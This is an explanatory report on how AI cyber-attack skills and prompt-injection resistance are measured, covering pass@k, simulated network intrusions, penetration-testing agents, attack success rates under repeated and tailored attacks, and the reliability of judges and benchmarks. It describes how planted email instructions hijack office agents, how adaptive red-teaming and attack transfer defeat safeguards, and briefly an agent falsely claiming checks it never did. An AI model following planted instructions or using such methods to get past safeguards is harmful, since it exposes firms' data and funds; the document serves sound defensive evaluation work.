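| UK and US institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 65% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | 12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 16 | 81% |
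| Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 96% |

Testers have good reasons to choose different values of k. Testing whether an attack is possible at all takes many attempts, because even a rare success matters. For comparing two strong models, one attempt is often better, since a large k pushes both scores towards 100%. Cost also limits k. An attempt on a simulated network can use 100 million tokens, so repeating it 30 times is much more expensive than repeating a short puzzle.

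Converting a score from one k to another using only the average can produce a large error. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. According to noze, it solved 68.7%, so it kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once. Comparing Sol's four-attempt score with another model's one-attempt score would give Sol an unfair advantage of about 13 points.

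The meaning of a pass@k score can be unclear even when k is stated. For its capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI makes 16 attempts and reports pass@12 over "the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). Suppose an agent succeeds once in 16 attempts. The standard formula gives a pass@12 of 75%, because a quarter of the possible groups of twelve leave out the success. If "best set" means the most favourable twelve attempts, the agent scores 100%, because that set always includes the success, and the measure is equivalent to pass@16.

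### Partial credit

If scoring depends only on capturing the flag, an agent that finds the flaw but fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never understood the task. Cybench therefore also splits each task into questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. The agent answers them in order, and its score is the share it answers correctly.

In one published example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag, for a partial score of 4/5. An agent that answered the first four and missed the flag would have the same score, although it would not have completed the attack. The questions also act as hints, so Zhang, Perry and colleagues separately report captures without hints, captures with hints, and the share of questions answered.

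ExploitBench gives partial credit without hints. It tests agents on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and counts how many of 16 levels of control the agent reaches. An agent that can run any code it chooses earns all 16. An average of 50% could mean that an agent took full control through half of the flaws and got nowhere with the others, or that it got halfway with every one. The first agent is already dangerous, while the second may not be able to complete any attack. But a modest improvement could let the second complete many, and a test that recorded only complete attacks would not show how close it was.

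### An attacker with $36 to spend

The usual test counts the successes of an agent that stays the same, but an attacker can spend money on improving the agent first. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much that helps, using an open model from 2024 with 32 billion parameters and tasks from a competition for high school students. They held back 36 tasks for testing and used 54 others for practice.

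They changed five things:

- the number of fresh attempts, from 1 to 10
- the number of steps in each attempt, from 10 to 30
- the task prompt, which the model rewrote after each failure
- the model itself, which they trained on 33 of its own successful runs
- the agent's workflow, which the model redesigned and tried out on the practice tasks

None of these required help from an expert or a stronger model. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks with one attempt of up to 20 steps per task. Eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip, costing less than $36, raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

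Part of the gain comes from the larger k, because the baseline is a single attempt and the improved score allows several. But rewriting the prompt after each failure did better than repeating the same attempt, and ordinary pass@k does not measure that extra gain. In the training experiment, training for longer raised the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) on the practice tasks but made the attempts less varied, so the agent did worse when it had many. A tester who looked only at pass@1 could therefore misjudge which version is more dangerous.

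The 40% shouldn't be applied to a current model. The model was small, the tasks were easy, and each of the 36 test tasks was worth nearly 3 points. A model that already solves almost everything has little room to improve on the same test. The argument for a more flexible test still holds, because anyone who can use a model can usually retry, allow more steps and rewrite the prompt, while retraining requires access to the model's weights. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues recommend that testers raise the numbers of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

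More attempts on the same target help only if the attacker can start over. An attacker can copy a file and work on it as often as he likes, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues therefore use pass@1 for targets that keep track of earlier attempts and pass@k for those that can be reset. That is right for an attack on one particular firm, but an attacker who doesn't care which firm he robs can make first attempts on many. If an agent had a 2% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 similar wholesalers, it would break into an average of 20 with one attempt at each.

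### Networks, recent flaws and task length

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill in one place. In a network range, a simulated network of many computers, the agent has to move from one machine to another and complete the steps of a long attack in the right order. The UK's AI Security Institute began with simpler tests in 2023 and has been making them harder since. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

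One of its ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. A report could describe that as a 20% success rate, a pass@5 of 78%, or "completed the range". All three are correct, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

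The chance of success against a real company could be lower. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the institute's ranges had no active defenders or security software, and that the agent faced no consequences for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. The pass@5 of 78% therefore applies to an attacker who can fail up to four times without being noticed.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, measured attack skills and the ability to avoid detection separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Many firms, probably including the wholesaler,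 are not fully hardened.

Testers have also turned to real flaws. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out within weeks, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39.0% on a version built from flaws dating from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the older ones during training. Either way, the 100% score is a poor guide to how the model would do against a newly discovered flaw.

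ExploitGym has the opposite problem, in that some of its 898 flaws may not let an attacker take control. Its developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% do, so a perfect agent would score about 65%. If OpenAI used the same tasks and settings, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be 61% to 71% of the highest possible score.

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to measure tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. Testers estimate the length of the longest tasks a model completes at a chosen success rate, and they can keep adding longer ones. In November 2025, the UK institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for security tasks. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*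 (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It isn't yet clear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

### When the agent reports flaws that aren't there

Firms also use penetration testing, in which they hire people, and increasingly AI agents, to attack their systems with permission and report what they find. A single captured flag is a poor measure of this work because an attacker needs only one weakness, while the firm wants a list of all of them without having to check many false reports.

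Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tested penetration-testing agents on three deliberately vulnerable web applications in which security researchers had listed 108 flaws. One application came from a capture-the-flag test with a single flag, but it contained 20 flaws. The team, most of whom work for the security firm Ethiack, compared nine combinations of harness and model, running each three times on each application.

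They measured precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of known flaws that the agent reports. If an agent examined the wholesaler's web shop, which had 60 known flaws, and reported 32 of them plus 8 that didn't exist, its precision would be 80% and its recall 53%. Checking the 8 false reports, at two hours each, would waste two working days.

No combination of harness and model found all the known flaws in one run. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best recall and was the cheapest and fastest, but nearly one in five of its findings was false. The harness Strix, with the same model, had a precision of about 95% but missed more flaws. A third harness, PentAGI, found the most serious flaws, but it cost more and produced the most false findings. The measured cost covers computing but not the hours people spend checking reports, so the agent with the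 lowest measured cost may not be the cheapest overall.

Repeated runs helped some agents much more than others. When Conde and colleagues combined the findings from three runs, Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and stayed precise. PentAGI with the same model added so many false findings that its combined score on a measure favouring precision was lower than its average for a single run. Pass@k could not have shown this drop. It ignores failures, so it cannot fall as k rises, even though each false finding adds to somebody's workload.

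The list of known flaws was incomplete at first. If an agent reports a real flaw that the researchers missed, the scoring program counts it as false, so Conde and colleagues recommend that experts review unmatched findings from time to time. A small AI model matched the findings to the list, and on a sample of 50 findings that experts had already classified, it made about one error per run. The study did not measure whether the agents avoided damaging the systems they tested, which a firm would want to know before using one to test its web shop.

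### From test scores to practical gain

A large jump in test scores may not lead to an equally large jump in what people achieve. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. No test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked for evidence from real-world use.

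At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software and offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. But earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. This is the attempt-budget problem on a much larger scale, since a better model and a larger k both produce more discoveries.

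The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one additional minor flaw and gave four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But this was only one well-checked program, and other users were more impressed. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that AI clearly got much better at exploiting flaws, but that the improvement in finding them may be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

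Finding flaws and exploiting them are skills that don't always improve together. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model got better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that users in real settings found the models might still need significant human expertise. A test that an agent passes alone can therefore overstate what an untrained attacker would achieve with it on a messier target, and understate what an expert could achieve.

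For the wholesaler, a high score shows what a model could do if someone misused it with the right tools, but not how often that would happen. That depends on who has access, how readily the model refuses, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. The model on sale may also differ from the one tested. For example, GPT-6 Astra's highest security scores come from a version that OpenAI doesn't ship.

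A low score is weak evidence that a model can't attack a system, because the model may have got stuck before reaching it. At first, no model could complete Cooling Tower, the UK institute's simulated industrial control system. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview had stalled in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure didn't measure its ability to attack that equipment. The stronger version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to its partners later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

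The wholesaler is also at risk from models it never bought, because an attacker can use any model he can get. If models like Mythos become widely available, Epoch AI expects firms will have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Installing updates promptly helps protect the wholesaler from these attacks, but a good security score for its own office agent does not.

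## How often do planted instructions take over an agent when the attacker keeps trying?

An attacker may be able to get the wholesaler's customer list without breaking into a computer, by hiding an instruction in an email to the office agent. The usual measure of how well an agent resists this kind of prompt injection is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates range from 0% to more than 80%. Differences between models explain part of that range, but a single model's rate can rise across most of it when the attacker gets more attempts or uses better attacks.

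### What counts as a takeover

A prompt injection test gives the agent two tasks. The user sets an ordinary one, such as refunding Dana Whitlock, and the attacker hides another in something the agent will read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls the attacker's task the injection task. In the tests CAISI described on its *Technical Blog* in January 2025, an agent counts as hijacked if it completes this task.

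This definition ignores what happens to the user's task. An agent might forward the customer list, refund Whitlock and report "Refunded £86 and told her", and the clerk would have no reason to look further. Another agent might ignore the hidden instruction but also fail to issue the refund. Its ASR would be zero, though anyone could stop the office's work by sending it suspicious emails. AgentDojo, a test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, therefore measures useful work as well as resistance to attack, as the guide Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains.

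Partial execution is harder to score. In one of CAISI's injection tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent email, and then send the user a ransom demand. An agent that only emailed the files would not have completed the task, but the stranger would have the files. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore most likely to miss harm in long attacks, which may also be the most harmful.

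Averaging over several injection tasks also hides differences in harm. CAISI reports an average success rate of 57% across five tasks, which range from sending a stranger a harmless email to the ransom attack. Running a malicious script often succeeded, and it is serious because the script can enable further attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but most firms would worry about it far more than about the harmless email.

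The denominator also affects the rate. Suppose 100 poisoned emails produce 6 leaks, an ASR of 6%, but in 25 of the 100 episodes the agent's tool call was too garbled for the harness to run. A tester who counts only valid outputs would report 6 in 75, or 8%. That figure is a better guide to whether the agent resists planted instructions, because garbling a call is not resistance, but the 6% is a better guide to what would happen if the wholesaler installed the agent today.

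For its browser agents, Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of test environments in which at least one did. Its automated attacker adapted to the agent and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 76% of environments. If every attempt succeeded in a few environments and none did in the rest, that share could be as low as 1.4%.

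### More attempts

ASR@k allows k attempts per goal and counts the goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, so it is the attacker's version of pass@k. When CAISI ran each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. That was still well below 100%, so some of the attacks must have been much harder to carry out than others.

CAISI's agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

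How the attacker uses his attempts can matter as much as how many he gets. He can resend the same email, which may work on a later try because the model's replies vary at random. He can try different attacks, which helps if the agent always resists some of them. He can also revise an attack based on how the agent responds. CAISI's 25 attempts repeated the same attack, so an attacker who varied or adapted the attack would probably have done better with the same number.

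An outside attacker can often buy access to the same model the wholesaler's agent uses, give it similar tools, and practise in private. He can then study its responses even if he never learns what the wholesaler's agent did with his email, and the wholesaler would see only the finished attack.

### Attacks written for the target

Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed specifically at the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

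The team tested the new attacks on tasks it hadn't used to develop them, so the 81% can't come from tailoring the attack to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat workspace, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the wholesaler's office.

The 11% and 81% rates are for the same agent. Before this exercise, the upgraded model had looked much safer than its predecessor because it resisted the attacks in earlier tests. Those tests showed that the old attacks no longer worked, but that matters little if an attacker can write new ones in a few days or weeks.

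A low rate for a new defence needs the same caution. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the structured format in which agents usually receive their list of tools makes a model less likely to refuse. Their safeguard, SafeKeep, has the model judge the request using a plain-text version of the list before letting the agent use its tools. On a benchmark of planted instructions, SafeKeep cut the average attack success rate across four models from 25.6% to 2.5%.

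That is a large improvement, and the researchers' experiments on the models' internal workings support their explanation for it. But the 2.5% applies only to the attacks in the benchmark. An attacker who knew about SafeKeep could target the judging step, and measuring how often that succeeds would require a test that includes such attacks.

### What 272,000 attacks showed

Public competitions can get many people to adapt their attacks. Gray Swan ran a large one with the UK and US institutes and several AI companies, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results. According to Gray Swan's own summary (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Entrants tried to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is a stricter goal than in CAISI's tests. They succeeded at least once against every model.

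That result was almost certain in advance because each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average. Even if each attack had an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of succeeding, a model would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once. The differences between models are more informative. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and that more capable models were not consistently safer.

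Success rates from a competition are hard to apply elsewhere because they include the attackers' failed drafts. An entrant who finds a working attack on the 50th try has a success rate of 2%, but may then be able to reuse that attack many times.

After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A firm that uses a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against stronger ones. A robust model can also look almost immune to attack when tested only with attacks developed against weaker models.

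### The developers' own figures

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic reported results from it in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked well across models. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
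|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection, while the rival models ran as sold and may have had some, so Anthropic's lead on this benchmark is probably real.

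It is less clear how Fable 5.1 would do against attacks written for it. Anthropic leaves out models that entrants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to those models would put them at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means every model in the table faced attacks written for other models. Attacks written for weaker models rarely work on stronger ones, so the results probably overstate robustness most for the most robust model.

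Fable 5.1's filter also diverted 23% of the episodes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that this did not reduce robustness, because attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 diverted episodes and 4 of 5,471 others. The two rates are nearly equal, but the first is based on a single success, so the true rate for diverted episodes could plausibly be as high as 0.34%, more than four times the rate observed in the others.

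Adding attacks to a benchmark can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added 9 scenarios and 670 attacks and began to include diverted episodes.

The attack success rate also depends on the type of agent. After 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called other tools. The overall rate of 1.0% is therefore an underestimate for an agent that clicks through strangers' web pages. The gap was even wider for the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt on an agent that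 controlled a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The next table compares older Claude models with and without extra safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and a dash means that no figure was given.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of all attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 1 | 17.8% | – |
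| Opus 4.6, screen control | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, but only about a quarter of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6. The models and tests differ, but the larger number of attempts could alone produce such a gap. If a safeguard lowers the chance of success per attempt from 8% to 1.4%, and attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 200 attempts still has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

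Some of Anthropic's products now use two layers of protection. One looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, and 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. Testing each layer separately can't show which case applies, so the tester has to attack both layers together.

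Comparisons between cards can also mislead. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in its coding test, yet an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in coding. The newer model may have been weaker, or its test harder.

The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The site also notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

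OpenAI's figures come from different attacks, so they can't be ranked against Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions planted in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses, also attacked Sol directly, acting as a user trying to override higher-priority instructions. About 0.05% of those attacks worked. Sol was about 75 times as likely to fail against planted instructions as against these direct attacks, so the 3.77% figure is more relevant to a firm whose agent reads outside material.

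### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Few testers can make 1,000 attempts at every goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that predicts the result of that many attempts from far fewer.

SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and that attempts are independent. It also assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many goals have a chance close to zero. The tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that fit the counts best. The most accurate version of the method then predicts the ASR for a larger number of attempts, N, as

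ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

In other words, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share of goals not yet reached by the same factor. In the published rates for Opus 4.5, the attacker failed 66.4% of the time with 10 attempts and 37% of the time with 100, so the tenfold increase multiplied the failure rate by 0.56, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. Multiplying by 0.56 again gives a failure rate of 21% for 1,000 attempts, or an ASR of about 79%. This is only a rough calculation, because SABER would estimate α from the successes on each goal.

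Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of jailbreak, two chat models and two judges. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, and the predictions differed from the actual results by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Plugging in each request's observed success rate, which also underestimates pass@k, gave an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

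Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. After 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466 attempts for one combination of attack, model and judge, and the true number was 484. For two other combinations, their predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

Their results also show that ranking attacks by their success on the first attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained model. The random attack was ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

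These experiments used jailbreaks of chat models, so SABER's accuracy for planted instructions is unknown. Two of its assumptions could fail for agents. The first is that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from his failures will probably do better than SABER predicts. The second is that every goal can be reached with enough attempts, since the formula approaches 100% as their number grows. If the wholesaler's harness makes payments above £100 impossible, SABER would overestimate the risk of one.

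SABER also needs enough successful attacks to estimate how the chance of success varies between goals. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in just 5 of 7,124 episodes on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a prediction for 1,000 attempts would be close to a guess.

### An agent that reads strangers' email every day

The wholesaler can't choose k for its office agent, because anyone who knows the address can send another email. Even one email can provide many attempts. If the agent summarises the whole inbox every morning, it rereads a planted instruction each day until someone deletes the message. If each reading carried an independent 1% chance that the agent would follow the instruction, the chance of it doing so at least once in 30 mornings would be 26%.

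A low average may also hide one very good attack. If a test of 1,000 attacks gives an ASR of 0.1%, each attack might work once in 1,000 tries, which would be a small and steady risk, or one attack might work every time and the other 999 never. Anyone who found an attack that always works could use it on every firm with the same agent. Developers could show which case applies by publishing the best attack's success rate, retested on fresh episodes, alongside the average.

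A one-attempt rate is useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks. But for an agent that reads outside email, the more relevant figure is the rate after many attempts by an attacker who tailors them to that agent and its safeguards. If the wholesaler can't get that figure, it would be wise to assume that a planted instruction will eventually work, and to require a person's approval before the agent sends customer records to an outside address.

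## Can the graders and the test scenarios be trusted?

An attack success rate of 0.1% is only as accurate as the judge that counted the successes. It also depends on the scenarios, because a tester can't count a failure that no scenario provokes. Judging errors or missing scenarios can each distort a score by more than the difference between two competing products.

### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it examines | A mistake it could make at the wholesaler |
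|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The log of tool calls | Passes an email that tells a customer what the supplier charges, because the agent may send email |
| State check | The files and records at the end of the episode | Misses a customer record that the agent read without permission but did not change |
| AI model | The whole episode | Accepts the agent's statement that it checked an invoice, though the log shows no such check |
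| Person | The whole episode | Overlooks one bad call in a log of sixty |

A tester who finds a mistake in a fixed rule or a state check can correct the program and grade the episodes again, but an AI judge's mistakes are harder to predict. Testers usually compare these graders with people, who are slow and don't always agree with each other, as in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

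A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe episodes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe episodes that it passes. The rate it reports is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

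If an AI judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 4% of the office agent's episodes, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%. The table shows where the difference comes from in a test of 10,000 episodes.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Safe episodes | 296 | 9,574 | 9,870 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the judge's flags are false alarms. It wrongly flags only 3% of safe episodes, but safe episodes outnumber unsafe ones 76 to 1. Its overall accuracy of 96.8% does not show this problem, and a judge that passed every episode would score 98.7%.

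When failures are common, the same judge reports too few of them. Its false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of 13%, and above that rate the missed failures outnumber the false alarms. If it flagged 50% of episodes, the true failure rate would be 61%.

For rare failures, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 98% instead of 97%, the true rate in the example would be 2.6%, and with 96% it would be zero. A tester would need human verdicts on well over a thousand safe episodes to distinguish these specificities. Having a person read every flagged episode often takes less work. In the example, that person would read 400 episodes and confirm 104 failures, leaving only the 26 that the judge missed. Those are harder to find, since a random sample of 100 passed episodes would contain none of them about three times out of four.

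### One judge, two products

The correction works only if the judge errs as often on the episodes it grades as on those used to check it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy on each system reports average failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second if it flags 76% of the first system's failures and 16% of its safe replies, but 90% of the second's failures and 30% of its safe replies. Correcting each average with the judge's flagging rates for that system brings both back to 50%.

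Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a characteristic safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made such errors with other models. They recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

An AI judge may also favour its own work. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models gave a transcript higher marks when told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The test would not detect a judge that prefers Claude's style without knowing who wrote the transcript.

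### How an AI judge did on office work

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint test of how agents handle confidential data when nobody is attacking them. The test covered 12 ordinary jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or answering a customer about a late delivery. An AI judge checked the agents' work on each job against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, which Baek, Noh and colleagues kept factual where they could. For example, the judge had to decide whether any email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for programs, rather than whether it disclosed anything sensitive.

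People then checked the verdicts in a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 in Korea's. Agreement was very high, but a run counted as fully correct and safe only if the agent met every criterion, so one wrong verdict could change the run's result. In Singapore's sample, agreement was 99.3% for criteria but 91.7% for runs. The agreement rate also doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures, so a reader can't use it in the correction formula.

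Some disagreements were about what should count as safe. One agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it because it had disclosed nothing. The human annotator decided that the criterion did not apply because the agent had never seen the secrets.

### Scenarios that never put the agent to the test

Defences can get credit in the same way for attacks that would have failed anyway. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), none of the 14 attack runs with a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, produced an unauthorised effect. But with no defences, only 7 of 14 runs produced one, and those 7 came from four of the seven scenarios. In the other three scenarios, there may have been nothing for the sandbox to stop. The sandbox also blocked both legitimate uploads in the test.

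Running each attack without the defence shows which scenarios work, but not which dangerous situations the benchmark leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SafeAudit to look for those. It turns a benchmark into a short list of safety rules, then searches for dangerous cases that the rules don't prevent.

1. A model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule that would have prevented the failure. If an office agent had paid a fake invoice, the rule might be "MUST compare the bank account on an invoice with the supplier's record before paying".
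2. A program picks the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the rule that fixes the most of the remaining ones, and so on. People remove duplicates, which leaves 7 to 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
3. A model writes 500 new cases. It first lists sequences of tool calls in which something could go wrong, then invents realistic requests that lead to them.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules added to its instructions one after another. A case drops out as soon as an AI judge finds the agent's behaviour safe. The share of the 500 cases still unsafe after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

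In one case SafeAudit found, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email that may have been malicious. At the wholesaler, that mistake could send a payment to a thief while the correspondence looked normal.

### How much the benchmarks missed

Chen, Yan and colleagues report that existing benchmarks missed more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. They tested AGENT-SAFETYBENCH, AgentHarm and ToolSafety, which covers the misuse of outside services. The table shows the share each benchmark missed, averaged over the four environments they took from it.

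| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-SAFETYBENCH | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The 20% figure is a rough summary of very different results. The rate exceeded 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations of agent and environment, but in none of the AgentHarm combinations.

All three models date from 2024. In a further test of newer models on five AGENT-SAFETYBENCH environments, the uncovered rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. Both faced the same benchmark, so the rate depends on the agent at least as much as on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates on AGENT-SAFETYBENCH, but this may be partly because it was less competent, as it also completed the fewest harmless tasks.

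The judge's reported accuracy was 91.5%. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 56.4% to 45.8% in the email environment but raised it from 37.8% to 43.6% in banking. GPT-5's rates are low enough that a few kinds of false alarm, repeated under every rule, could account for much of them. Chance lowers the rates, because each new rule gives the agent another run and one safe run removes a case.

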